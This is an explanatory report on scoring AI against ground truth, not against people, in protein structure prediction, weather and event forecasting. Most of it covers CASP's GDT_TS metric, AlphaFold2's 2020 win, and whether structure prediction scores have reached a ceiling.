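# Measuring AI above human level in protein structure prediction, weather forecasting and event forecasting

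## What does it mean to score AI against reality instead of against people?

In protein structure prediction, weather forecasting and event forecasting, people and now AI systems give answers before anyone can check them. A structure predictor works out the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. A weather forecaster predicts, for example, the path of a hurricane. An event forecaster gives the probability that something will happen by a certain date, for instance that a central bank will cut interest rates before June. Later, a laboratory experiment, weather records or news reports provide the outcome, called the ground truth, and anyone can use it to calculate how far off the prediction was.

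Most comparisons of AI with people instead measure what share of people a system beats, how often its answers agree with people's answers, or how often people prefer its work. These scores are human-anchored, because people define the scale. A reality-scored metric measures distance from ground truth, so researchers can compute it even if no person has ever attempted the task. The choice between the two hardly matters while AI systems are much worse than people, but it starts to matter around the level of the best people, because several human-anchored scales end there.

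### Scales that people define

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2023) presents a well-known scale that grades AI systems by the share of skilled adults they match or outperform. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI as capable as a person at most tasks.) Systems at the 50th percentile are "Competent", those at the 90th are "Expert" and those at the 99th are "Exceptional". The top level, "Superhuman", is for systems that outperform 100% of humans, and the paper gives AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein structure predictor, as an example. Because the scale has no higher level, a successor to AlphaFold with half its error would get the same label.

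In an invented example, ten forecasters predict where a series of storms will be in two days. The best forecaster misses by 60 km on average, AI system A by 50 km and system B by 10 km. Both systems beat all ten people, so both score 100% on a percentile scale, and no later system can score higher. Measured in kilometres, B's error is a fifth of A's, and a later system that missed by 5 km would halve B's error. The kilometre scale also has a limit, at zero error, but that limit doesn't depend on how well the best forecaster does.

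Other human-anchored scales end at different points. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a score from 0% to 100%, where 100% stands for the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues try to extend the upper end. They set a test item's level at −log(*p*), where *p* is the share of the world's population that would get it right. If the logarithm has base 10, one person in ten can solve a level 1 item and one in 100,000 a level 5 item. With about eight billion people alive, the scale stops at level 9.9, for an item that only one person can solve. If nobody can solve an item, *p* is zero and the logarithm is undefined.

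Romero and colleagues also draw on an older distinction from psychological testing between norm-referenced scores, which place someone within a group, and criterion-referenced scores, which compare performance with a fixed standard, such as how many two-digit numbers a person can remember. A storm forecast's error in kilometres is criterion-referenced in this sense because it is measured from the storm's actual position.

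Scoring AI by its agreement with human labels can rank a worse system above a better one. Suppose annotators label 100 pictures and get five wrong. A system that is right every time agrees with them on 95 pictures, while a system that gives the same labels as they do, mistakes included, agrees on all 100. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) distinguishes this agreement from accuracy against the truth, which it calls oracle accuracy, and shows that one can sometimes use agreement to bound oracle accuracy.

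Their argument sets an upper bound on the annotators' average accuracy and a lower bound on the model's. If two annotators are each right with probability *a*, and one being right does not make the other less likely to be right, then both are right at least *a*² of the time. They agree whenever both are right, so *a* can be at most the square root of their rate of agreement. Annotators who agree on 81% of items are therefore at most 90% accurate on average. The model's accuracy, in turn, is at least its rate of agreement with the annotators' combined label. A model with 93% agreement would then be better than the average annotator, though not necessarily better than the best one. This lower bound assumes that where the combined label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right label than to repeat the mistake, which seems doubtful for a model that learned from the same annotators.

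Preference votes replace the label with a choice between two pieces of work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, collected tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals in each occupation then compared work by AI models with work by a human expert, without being told which was which. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons, and newer models have done so in well over half. A win rate against a fixed opponent can't exceed 100%, but Patwardhan and colleagues count it as an advantage that the human expert can be replaced with ever stronger models, so the measure has no upper limit. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* has a version of this that uses Elo ratings, which, as in chess, turn wins and losses among the competitors into a score with no maximum. Its three leading models score 1866, 1857 and 1856.

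That removes the upper limit of the scale, but people still judge the work. Patwardhan and colleagues found that their human graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. A system's work could keep improving with little gain in its score if the graders do not recognise the improvement or do not agree that it is one.

### What a human baseline has to state

Human results still matter when AI is scored against reality. Whether a 50 km miss is good or bad depends on how close others came on the same storms. The human baseline is the score that a stated group of people got on the same metric under stated conditions. To interpret it, a reader needs to know who the people were, how many there were, what tools and how much time they had, and which cases they worked on.

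An AI's result can change a lot depending on which people it is compared with. OpenAI's GPT-4 became known for scoring in the 90th percentile on the US bar exam. A re-analysis described in the newsletter One Useful Thing put the model, with the right prompting, in the 69th percentile overall and in the 48th among those who passed. The same model could therefore be described as better than most lawyers or slightly worse than the typical new lawyer, depending on the comparison group.

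The number of people sampled matters most for claims about the best human. The best of a thousand forecasters will usually outscore the best of ten, partly through talent and partly through luck. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) consider requiring a system to match the highest score in a human sample, but note that the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate. They propose rating each system by the percentage of the sample it outscores. They want further scrutiny even for a system in the 99th percentile, because no practical sample covers the whole range of human ability.

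Burnell and colleagues want people and AI to have the same instructions, response format and access to external aids. Morris and colleagues lean towards whatever comparison is informative in practice. Their example is self-driving cars, where the relevant human driver has modern driver assistance, since that is who would otherwise be driving. The two rules can conflict, as they do in forecasting. A hurricane specialist works with computer models, so the "human" forecast already comes from a person and software together. Removing the software would give a purer human baseline, but one of little use.

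A fair comparison between an AI system and people requires forecasts made at the same time, because a forecaster who commits six hours later has six more hours of observations. It also requires the same cases, because a system that skips the hard ones will look good against people who had to take them all. If the data still do not show a clear difference between the system and the human baseline, the result is parity, even when one average is a little higher.

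Many publications leave such details out. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of AI systems' chemical and biological abilities. It asks developers to describe how they recruited their human sample and elicited its performance, and how the human test differed from the AI test. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) examines studies in which people judge generated text. It reviews 284 conference papers by hand and more than 1,800 others with the help of a language model, and finds widespread gaps in reporting, including on who supplied the judgements.

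### Skill scores

There is also a way to put an error in context without any people. Some storms move steadily and are easy to forecast, others loop and stall, so an average miss depends partly on the year's weather. Forecasters correct for this by running a deliberately simple forecast on the same cases and asking how much smaller the real forecast's error is. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, give the formula that the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) uses. In general terms it is:

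skill (%) = 100 × (error of the reference forecast − error of the forecast) / error of the reference forecast

If the simple reference forecast misses by 200 km and the forecast being scored misses by 50 km, skill is 100 × (200 − 50) / 200 = 75%. A perfect forecast scores 100%, one as accurate as the reference scores 0%, and a worse one scores below 0%.

This kind of scoring depends on a sensible reference. For storm tracks, the NHC uses CLIPER5, a statistical model with inputs such as the storm's current motion but no information about the current state of the atmosphere. Its errors should be large in difficult years and small in easy ones, and to some extent they are. Cangialosi and colleagues report that over 1990–2009, CLIPER5's errors explained 67% of the year-to-year variance in the NHC's own track errors one day ahead, but only 23% five days ahead. They call the reference suitable,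 if imperfect, for judging a whole season, and less useful for a single storm.

### What can stop a score from rising

A score that has stopped improving may have reached a ceiling, a level above which it either cannot rise or no longer distinguishes better systems from worse ones. A ceiling can have at least three causes.

One limit is the test's maximum score. A twenty-word spelling test cannot distinguish a child who can spell only those twenty words from one who can spell twenty thousand. This problem is now common in AI testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench, where a better model could not score higher.

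Reference error is error in the ground truth itself and is unrelated to the reference forecast in the skill formula. You can't use a bathroom scale that is off by a kilogram to tell whose guess of a person's weight was right to within 100 grams. Hurricane records have this kind of error. After a storm, the NHC produces a "best track", a deliberately smoothed version of the storm's path. Cangialosi and colleagues note that it can lie 5–10 miles or more from where the eye actually was at a given hour, so a forecast that hit the eye exactly would count as a miss of that size. This matters little for five-day forecasts, whose average official miss in 2025 was 162 nautical miles, but it is significant for 12-hour forecasts, whose average miss was 20.

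Irreducible error is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the information available. Nobody can expect to call more than half the tosses of a fair coin correctly, however skilled they are and however accurately someone records the results. More information about the toss, such as from a high-speed camera, might make better predictions possible.

A plateau alone does not show which of these is the cause. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 language-model benchmarks and found nearly half of them saturated, meaning that the leading models score close to the highest level observed and too close together to rank reliably. Their saturation index divides the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. It does not use human performance, and they point out that a benchmark can still separate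 models after they pass human level.

But Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so their index detects that scores are bunched together without explaining why. They acknowledge that leading models may also bunch together because they share weaknesses, and that a new kind of model may then pull ahead. A fourth possible explanation for a flat score is therefore that there is no ceiling and the systems are not good enough yet. Telling these explanations apart requires an independent estimate of the limit, for example from repeated measurements of the same outcome.

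### Why these three fields

Few fields have a ground truth that is independent of human opinion. For tasks without one, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, suggest looking for contradictions, such as a chess program giving opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. Finding a contradiction proves that the model has made an error, but a model with no contradictions may still be wrong, and the check doesn't measure how far its answers are from the truth.

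In protein structure prediction, weather forecasting and event forecasting, evaluators can measure how far a prediction is from what was observed. The CASP contests score predicted protein structures with GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much of a protein's backbone is placed close to its experimental position. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) measures the distance between a storm's forecast centre and its recorded one. Event forecasters receive a Brier score, the mean squared difference between their probabilities and the outcomes, coded as 0 or 1. Predictors also have to answer before the outcome is public, so a system cannot simply have learned the answers from its training data, which is a persistent worry with published tests. Event forecasting is the least clear case of scoring against reality, because somebody has to interpret a question's wording and decide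 whether the event took place.

AI also has serious human competition in all three fields, from expert research groups, official hurricane specialists and people with long records of accurate probability forecasts. We need to know on which measures AI leads the best human baseline, by how much, and, where a score has stopped rising, why.

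## How does CASP score a protein structure, and how did AI pass the expert groups?

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and much of what it does depends on that shape. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids from DNA quickly and in bulk. Finding the shape requires an experiment, usually firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein or electrons at a frozen sample, and a single structure can take years. *AlphaFold* (2020), DeepMind's announcement of its result, reported about 180 million known protein sequences and about 170,000 known structures.

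Structure prediction means computing a protein's shape from its sequence. Trying every shape is infeasible, because a typical chain could take about 10^300 of them by one 1969 estimate. For decades, the best shortcut was to find a protein with a similar sequence whose structure experimenters had already solved, and use that structure as a template. Proteins without such a template were hard to predict.

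### A blind test every two years

CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has run every two years since John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded it in 1994. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. Experimenters tell the organisers about proteins whose structures they are about to solve, or have solved but not yet made public. The organisers release only the sequences. Entrants typically have three weeks to send back up to five models for each protein, marking one as their first choice. Independent assessors then measure how far each model is from the experimental structure.

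Assessors may not compete in the parts of the contest they judge, under the rules for the current round (CASP, 2026). The answers must also stay secret. In 2018 experimenters offered 75 proteins and complexes as targets, but according to *Target highlights in CASP13*, the organisers had to cancel eight because the structure was not ready in time or information about it came out early.

CASP14, held in 2020, is the most relevant round here. It drew 97 research groups from 19 countries, who submitted more than 67,000 predictions. Assessors split many of the larger proteins into domains, compact parts that can fold more or less on their own, and scored each domain separately. The official group ranking covers 92 domains.

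### How GDT_TS works

Biologists call each amino acid in a protein chain a residue. Every residue has a central carbon atom, the alpha carbon, and the line of alpha carbons traces the protein's backbone. GDT_TS uses only the positions of these atoms and measures distances in ångströms (Å). One ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.

A computer program lays the predicted backbone over the experimental one. It may shift and rotate the prediction but not bend it, and it searches for the placement that puts as many alpha carbons as possible within 1 Å of their experimental positions. It records the percentage of residues that meet this cutoff, then repeats the search with cutoffs of 2, 4 and 8 Å. GDT_TS is the average of the four percentages.

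Take an invented protein with 200 residues:

| Cutoff | Residues within the cutoff | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Å | 100 | 50% |
| 2 Å | 150 | 75% |
| 4 Å | 180 | 90% |
| 8 Å | 190 | 95% |

The score is (50 + 75 + 90 + 95) / 4 = 77.5. A residue that is almost exactly right counts towards all four percentages, one that is 3 Å off counts towards two, and one that is 10 Å off counts towards none.

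Because GDT_TS uses four cutoffs, a few large errors lower the score only a little. The older measure, root-mean-square deviation (RMSD), squares every distance, averages the squares and takes the square root, so a single loose end can dominate it. Suppose that model A places 90 of 100 residues within half an ångström of their true positions and the last ten 20 Å away, while model B places every residue 3 Å off. With the superposition held fixed, A has an RMSD of 6.3 Å and B has an RMSD of 3 Å, so B looks better. On GDT_TS, A scores 90 and B scores 50. Most biologists would probably prefer A because it places nearly all of the protein accurately.

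Kryshtafovych and colleagues say that the overall fold of the backbone is usually correct when GDT_TS is above 50. Moult has said that a score of around 90, which corresponds to an RMSD of roughly 1.5 Å, is informally considered competitive with experiment. Neither threshold depends on how well any person or group has done, so GDT_TS is a fully reality-scored metric.

GDT_TS is also fairly coarse at the top of its range. A model with every alpha carbon within 1 Å scores 100 whether its typical error is 0.9 Å or 0.1 Å. For finer comparisons, assessors use a stricter variant, GDT_HA, which halves all four cutoffs. Both scores ignore the side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the backbone, so a model can score well and still be wrong about details that matter, such as those that affect how a drug binds.

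### Ranking the groups

CASP converts GDT_TS into z-scores to rank entrants. A z-score is how many standard deviations a model's score is above or below the average of all the models for the same target. According to *TS Analysis*, CASP's official results page for 2020, the organisers calculate z-scores for every group's first-choice model, discard models with z-scores below −2, and recalculate with the rest, so that a few very poor models do not distort the average. They then raise any z-score below −2 to −2 and add up each group's z-scores over all targets.

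Groups gain nothing by skipping difficult proteins. One entrant in 2020 predicted a single domain and did well on it, with a z-score of 0.73, but its total was −181.3, which is consistent with a score of −2 for each of the 91 missing domains.

Unlike GDT_TS, a z-score depends on the other entries. If a model scores 80 on a target where the field averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, its z-score is 3. If the field later improves to an average of 75 with a standard deviation of 5, a model that also scores 80 gets a z-score of 1. When all the models are nearly alike, a difference of one or two points in GDT_TS can produce a large z-score. Summed z-scores can therefore show who won a round, but they shouldn't be used to compare rounds.

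In 2020 DeepMind's entry, AlphaFold2, had a summed z-score of 244.0. The runner-up, from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, had 90.8. Z-scores measure how far an entry stood above or below the field's average, so the ratio of 2.7 does not mean that AlphaFold2 was 2.7 times as accurate. Some accounts give the runner-up's score as 92.1, which comes from a version of the ranking that raises negative z-scores to zero. AlphaFold2's total is the same in both versions, so it scored at or above the field's average on all 92 domains.

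### Who the "human" groups are

CASP has two classes of entrant, servers and what it calls "human" groups. A server is a program that receives a sequence and must return its models within 72 hours without human help. Human groups are research groups that have the full three weeks. *Assessment of protein model structure accuracy estimation in CASP14* (Kwon, Won and colleagues, 2021) mentions two places where these groups may use their own intuition, in deciding how to split a protein into domains and in choosing which model to submit. They can also look at the servers' predictions, which CASP publishes shortly after the server deadline for each target (CASP, 2024).

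The human baseline in CASP has always been experts using software, since nobody works out the coordinates of a protein's atoms from its sequence unaided. *Topology evaluation of models for difficult targets in the 14th round* (Kinch, Pei and colleagues, 2021), the assessment of the hardest proteins in 2020, identifies a large cluster of "manual" groups that ranked and refined models made by servers. These groups generally did worse than the best servers. One that did better, FEIG-R2, started from the models of a single strong server, Zhang-Server. It improved 21 of the 23 models that already had roughly the right shape, by an average of 5 GDT_TS points.

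Human involvement seemed to help for a long time. *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* (Moult, Fidelis and colleagues, 2007) reported that the accuracy of servers was converging towards that of human teams, which implies that servers were still behind. There was still a gap in 2020, when Baker's two manual entries predicted the correct overall shape for almost 80% and 74% of the hardest proteins, and the two best servers for 63% and 61%. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods with human input beat servers for much of CASP's history, and describes it as noteworthy that a server had the best results on single proteins in 2024.

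It is hard to say how much of the expert groups' old advantage over servers came from human judgement, because the groups also had seven times as long, could run heavier calculations and could see the servers' answers. A server working under the same conditions might have closed some of the gap, but CASP was not set up to test this.

### Slow progress before 2018

Predictions improved slowly from the mid-1990s to 2016, mainly for proteins of moderate difficulty. The difficult ones "remained intractable", according to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*.

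Scores in one side contest within CASP went a long time without improving. From 1996 to 2020, entrants predicted which residues touch each other in the folded protein even though they are far apart along the chain. When two residues touch, a mutation in one often goes together with a compensating mutation in the other, so pairs that change together across related proteins in different species are likely to be neighbours. A reliable list of such contacts would greatly narrow the possible shapes.

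According to the CASP14 overview by Kryshtafovych and colleagues, the accuracy of the most confident predictions stayed at around 20% from 2000 to 2014, although the number of known sequences grew enormously. Better statistical methods raised it to just under 50% in 2016. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on examples, raised it to around 70% in 2018.

The score had been flat up to 2014 because the methods were poor. Gains over the next four years showed that sequences held more information about contacts than those methods had extracted, though the plateau could easily have been mistaken for a limit on that information.

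### CASP13 and CASP14

Whole-structure predictions improved sharply in 2018, along with contact predictions. Several groups had begun training networks to predict the distances between pairs of residues, then building structures to fit those distances. DeepMind entered CASP for the first time that year with the original AlphaFold, which used a similar approach. Kryshtafovych and colleagues describe AlphaFold as built very directly on ideas from the CASP community. On the hardest targets, the best models scored above 60, comfortably past the level at which the fold is usually right. According to *VHH Structural Modelling Approaches*, AlphaFold won the category for new folds, but Yang Zhang's group won the category for proteins with usable templates.

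For 2020 DeepMind built an entirely different system. AlphaFold2's network predicts the coordinates of the atoms directly, whereas the earlier system predicted distances and left another program to assemble the structure. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median GDT_TS of 92.4. The best of AlphaFold2's five models scored above 90 on 58 of the 92 domains and above 70 on 87 of them. For the hardest category, proteins with no detectable relative of known structure, DeepMind reports a median of 87.0.

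AlphaFold's lead is just as clear in ångströms. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median backbone error of 0.96 Å (95% confidence interval 0.85–1.16 Å), against 2.8 Å (2.7–4.0 Å) for the next best method. The two intervals are far apart. When side chains and all other atoms are included, the errors were 1.5 Å and 3.5 Å. These figures are RMSDs that leave out the worst-fitting 5% of residues in each protein, which guards against flaws in the experimental structure but can also hide some real prediction errors. DeepMind's announcement gave a plain RMSD of about 1.6 Å, which is not directly comparable with these figures.

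Kinch and colleagues compared AlphaFold2 with the best first-choice model that any other group had submitted for each of 38 difficult targets. This was a harder test than comparing it with any single group, since nobody could pick the best model for every target without knowing the answers. The selected models averaged 66.5 on GDT_TS, and AlphaFold2 averaged 84.6. Other groups beat AlphaFold2 on only two of these targets and, according to Kryshtafovych and colleagues, on only four in the whole contest. The gap varied a lot. On about 40% of the difficult targets, at least one other group came within 15% of AlphaFold2's score, while on ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes Covid-19, AlphaFold2 scored 87.0 and the next best model 42.9.

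Assessors knew AlphaFold2 only as group 427 when they met online in August 2020, and its results were good enough to arouse suspicion. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, written by researchers who took part, reports that the assessor Nick Grishin said the group was either close to solving the folding problem or had "cheated somehow". The researchers responded by adding a target from their own laboratory, a membrane receptor from a single-celled organism. They had tried and failed to solve its structure for close to a decade, so no solved structure could have leaked. AlphaFold2's model of the receptor scored around 80 and the next best around 55.

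The rest of the field had also improved. Servers in 2020 did about as well as the best entrants of any kind in 2018, including AlphaFold. The 2020 server results do not include AlphaFold2, because DeepMind did not enter it as a server.

### How much of AlphaFold2's result was manual?

DeepMind registered AlphaFold2 as a human group, so the best-known AI victory over expert groups was formally a victory by an expert group. This raises the question of how much the group's members contributed to the result.

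In *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14*, Jumper and colleagues say that almost all of their predictions came from the automated system without intervention. Researchers took weekly turns running the system and checking its output for warning signs, such as low confidence or five models that were suspiciously alike. The team made significant changes by hand on three targets.

The first was a protein that pumps drugs out of bacterial cells and can open towards either side of the membrane. All five of AlphaFold2's models showed nearly the same position. The team sorted the available templates by position and used them to make the system produce alternatives, one of which was the closest match among all submissions. On a very long chain of 2,180 residues, the system left parts unfolded, so the team predicted the protein in pieces and fed those back in as templates for the whole. For ORF8,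 which has few known relatives, they searched more databases, found five more related sequences and tried an experimental version of the network. The team's CASP conference slides, *AlphaFold 2*, list the manual work on ORF8 under "What went badly".

All this manual work raised AlphaFold2's average by 1.14 points of GDT_TS over what the automated system would have scored at the time. Over 92 domains, that adds up to about 105 points. Even if all of them had gone to the 38 difficult targets, they would account for less than 3 of the 18 points by which AlphaFold2 led the best of the rest. The team also improved the system during the contest, mainly by training it on longer stretches of protein. When they later ran the improved version on all the targets without manual help, it scored within 0.01 points of the first-choice models they had submitted. That rerun was not a blind entry, but it suggests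 that the manual work mostly made up for faults the team could fix.

Automation therefore explains little of the difference between AlphaFold2 and its rivals. The use of AI also explains little, because Kinch and colleagues found that the leading methods from the Baker and Zhang laboratories relied on deep learning too. In 2020 the expert groups lost to a much better network than their own, and the team behind it may also have been better funded. Kryshtafovych and colleagues note that DeepMind had more people on the problem than a typical academic group and unparalleled expertise in deep learning, but that it is unclear whether academic groups could have matched its computing power. All the other entrants together probably had far more people and computers, but these were divided among dozens of competing groups.

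## Have protein structure scores reached a ceiling?

By the next CASP round, in 2022, the rest of the field had adopted AlphaFold2. *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* (2023) reports that no single group stood out and that most of the best-scoring groups used AlphaFold2 in some form. Scores for single proteins barely rose in 2024, even though many groups also had AlphaFold3, Google DeepMind's newer system, which predicts the structures of other molecules as well as proteins.

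### Flat scores since 2020

To track progress from round to round, Kryshtafovych and colleagues take the best model that any group submitted for each protein or domain. The median GDT_TS of these models passed 90 in 2020, rose slightly in 2022 and hardly moved in 2024. The organisers think that for most proteins the models now match the experimental structures about as closely as experimental uncertainty allows, so the ceiling would come from errors in the reference structures rather than from the prediction methods.

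Part of the organisers' evidence is that recent gains have come from fewer poor models, while the top scores have stayed about the same. AlphaFold3 and ColabFold, a public server that runs AlphaFold2, had the same median score in 2024. AlphaFold3 had the higher average because it avoided some of ColabFold's worst results, beating it by more than 10 points on seven targets. The organisers found the same pattern when they counted how many targets had a model within various RMSD limits.

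Either a ceiling or a weakness shared across methods would produce this pattern. Most methods in 2024, especially the successful ones, incorporated some version of AlphaFold. If AlphaFold tends to get a certain kind of loop slightly wrong, most entrants will too, and picking the best of a hundred similar models won't help much.

The link between scores and the quality of the experiments is more direct evidence. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that predictions agreed better with experimental structures of higher resolution. They agreed less well with structures that break the usual rules of chemical geometry, which can be a sign of mistakes. We would expect both results if experimental errors were holding scores down. But flexible proteins are hard both to image and to predict, so flexibility may explain some of the correlation.

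Predictions also almost always agree less well with structures from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), a technique that studies proteins in solution. Kryshtafovych and colleagues say the reasons are not fully understood. The single proteins in 2024 included only one NMR target. Many models predicted a helix in place of one of its flexible loops. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the helix could be a real alternative shape, but further experiments would have to confirm this.

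The organisers' explanation accounts less well for the low scores of large proteins. For 21 proteins or domains, even the best model scored below 90, and 18 of these came from proteins with at least 500 residues. GDT_TS uses the same distance cutoffs for every protein, so a small error in angle can lower the score more in a large protein. If a model bends a hinge 2° too far, an atom 30 Å from the hinge moves by about 1 Å and an atom 100 Å away by about 3.5 Å. Some large proteins flex, and the experiment may have captured only one of several positions. Otherwise the bend is a prediction error that a better method could remove.

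Some low scores are clearly failures of prediction. One target in 2024 was a fragment of a bird virus protein, which the experimenters had cut at a point where the virus doesn't cut it. In the experimental structure, the loose end folds back and joins a sheet, but most predictions showed it sticking out as a long helix. Yuan and colleagues think the cut changed the protein's shape and that current methods are insensitive to such changes. A few groups got the fold right, notably one that generated a very large number of predicted structures, so the sequence contained enough information.

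### How far apart are two experiments?

Crystallographers have often solved the same protein in two crystal forms, where the molecules pack against different neighbours. The distance between two such structures shows how closely one experiment reproduces another. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) used 926 of these pairs as a benchmark for AlphaFold2.

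| Measure | AlphaFold2 and an experimental structure | Two experimental structures |
|---|---|---|
| Median RMSD of the alpha carbons | 1.0 Å | 0.6 Å |
| Alpha carbons more than 2 Å apart | 10% (very high-confidence residues only) | 5% |
| Side chains in a clearly different position | 20% | 6% |
| Side chains incompatible with the experimental data | 7% | 2% |

So AlphaFold2's predictions were further from the experimental structures than those structures were from each other. By a rough calculation, error in the experimental structures explains little of the 1.0 Å distance. If errors are independent, their squares add up, so two equally accurate experimental structures that lie 0.6 Å apart are each off by 0.6/√2, or about 0.4 Å. A prediction that measures 1.0 Å from such a structure then has an error of √(1.0² − 0.4²), or about 0.9 Å. A perfect prediction would have measured about 0.4 Å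 from the experimental structure.

Some of the 0.6 Å is a real difference in shape, because neighbouring molecules in a crystal can push a protein into a slightly different shape. Which crystal the experimenters will grow can't be predicted from the sequence alone, so this part of the difference is irreducible error. It limits the score in the same way as measurement error.

Terwilliger and colleagues also compared predictions directly with experimental data. X-ray crystallography yields a map of electron density. Experimenters build an atomic model to fit the map, then deposit the model in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive whose structures serve as the ground truth. Some researchers had argued that AlphaFold might be right where it disagrees with a deposited model. To test this, Terwilliger and colleagues computed 102 good-quality maps without using the deposited models. The deposited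 models had an average correlation with the maps of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match, and the predictions averaged 0.56. Bending the predictions to correct for long-range distortion raised their average only to 0.67. The software that made the maps started from AlphaFold predictions, so any bias in the maps should have favoured AlphaFold.

GDT_TS can be nearly flat while predictions are still measurably worse than experiments, because much of the remaining difference is either below its tightest cutoff or in the side chains, which it does not measure. Side-chain errors are no rarer where they are likely to matter most. Terwilliger and colleagues found incompatible side chains in 7% of the 733 residues mentioned by name in the publications describing the structures, the same rate as elsewhere.

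The crystal pairs also suggest a rough ceiling for GDT_TS. If 5% of alpha carbons are more than 2 Å apart, one experimental structure scored as a prediction of the other gets at most 95% at the 1 Å and 2 Å cutoffs. Its GDT_TS is then at most (95 + 95 + 100 + 100) / 4 = 97.5, ignoring the small gain from refitting the structures at each cutoff. The best models in CASP average around 90. That may leave several points to gain, mostly on large proteins, but far fewer than the 18 points by which AlphaFold2 beat the next-best method on difficult targets in 2020.

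These comparisons probably overstate the gap for the best models of 2024. Terwilliger and colleagues tested unmodified AlphaFold2, while the CASP figures use the best model from any group, chosen with hindsight. In *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025) see barely any room for improvement in the backbone, but say that local details, irregular regions and the effects of mutations remain challenging. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a bacterial enzyme with slightly bent helices, which most models predicted to be longer and straighter than they are.

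Checking whether a predicted structure is chemically plausible can't replace comparing it with experimental data. In the study by Terwilliger and colleagues, only 0.2% of AlphaFold's side chains had unusual shapes, compared with 1.5% in the deposited models. The predictions look better than the deposited models on this check, even though they fit the experimental maps worse. Real proteins have some unusual features, and a system that has learned what is typical will tend to replace them with typical ones.

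### When the prediction is more accurate than the reference

Deposited experimental models fit the data better than predictions on average, but a prediction can be right where the experimental model is wrong. Experimenters have to interpret their maps, and where a map is blurred they can misplace a loop or a side chain. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that computed structures are now good enough to help experimenters correct such minor errors. In 2024 an assessor checked experimental and computed models against maps from cryo-electron microscopy, which uses electrons to image frozen samples, and suggested possible improvements to three of the experimental structures.

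Predictions can also help researchers determine the experimental structure. An X-ray experiment records how strongly a crystal scatters X-rays in each direction, but not the phases (the relative timing of the waves), which researchers need to compute the map. A model that is similar enough to the real structure can supply approximate phases, a method called molecular replacement. *Target highlights in CASP14* reports that experimenters used models from CASP entrants to solve the structures of five targets in the 2020 round. *AlphaFold two years on* describes a larger test by Terwilliger and colleagues on 215 structures that had needed other methods, probably because molecular replacement had failed. Molecular replacement worked for 208 of them when AlphaFold's predictions were the starting models.

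In CASP, a model that is right where the experiment is wrong loses points. Suppose experimenters misplace a ten-residue loop by 5 Å in a protein of 100 residues. Model A puts every residue in its true position. Model B does the same except that it repeats the experimenters' mistake, so it matches the reference perfectly and scores 100. Model A's ten loop residues count only at the 8 Å cutoff, so it scores (90 + 90 + 90 + 100) / 4 = 92.5. The same reversal occurred with the annotators who mislabelled five pictures out of 100. It can change the ranking of models that are two points apart, but it matters little when the gap is 20 points.

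Errors in the reference can also raise scores if experimenters used a prediction to build it. Where the data are unclear, they may leave the predicted shape unchanged, and later predictions from a similar system will then match it even if it is wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing both the prediction and the reference with the raw measurements, as Terwilliger and colleagues did.

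### Where predictions still fall well short

Many proteins work by attaching to other molecules, and CASP scores these complexes separately. It scores protein complexes from 0 to 1 on interface contacts, the points where the proteins touch. The score combines the share of predicted contacts that are real with the share of real contacts that the model predicted. Scores rose sharply between 2020 and 2022 as groups applied AlphaFold's methods to complexes. In 2024 the best models averaged about 0.8, slightly more than in 2022, though Kryshtafovych and colleagues say that easier targets may explain some of the gain. They have no estimate of the ceiling but think it is probably above 0.8.

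Complexes of an antibody with its target (an antigen) are harder to predict. AlphaFold can use matching mutations to find contacts between proteins that evolved together, but an antibody and a virus have no such shared history. Of eight antibody-antigen targets in 2024, three had poor scores. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports a success rate of over 60% for the most successful group, kozakovvajda. The group began with an older, physics-based method that tries many ways of fitting two molecules together, and used versions of AlphaFold only to explore and refine the results.

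Newer systems have already improved on AlphaFold3 here. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of DeepMind, presented IsoDDE. Clinical Laboratory International reports that IsoDDE produced high-accuracy models for 39% of 334 antibody–antigen complexes that were new to the systems, compared with 17% for AlphaFold3. The low scores of 2024 were therefore not a ceiling, though 39% still leaves a lot of room for improvement.

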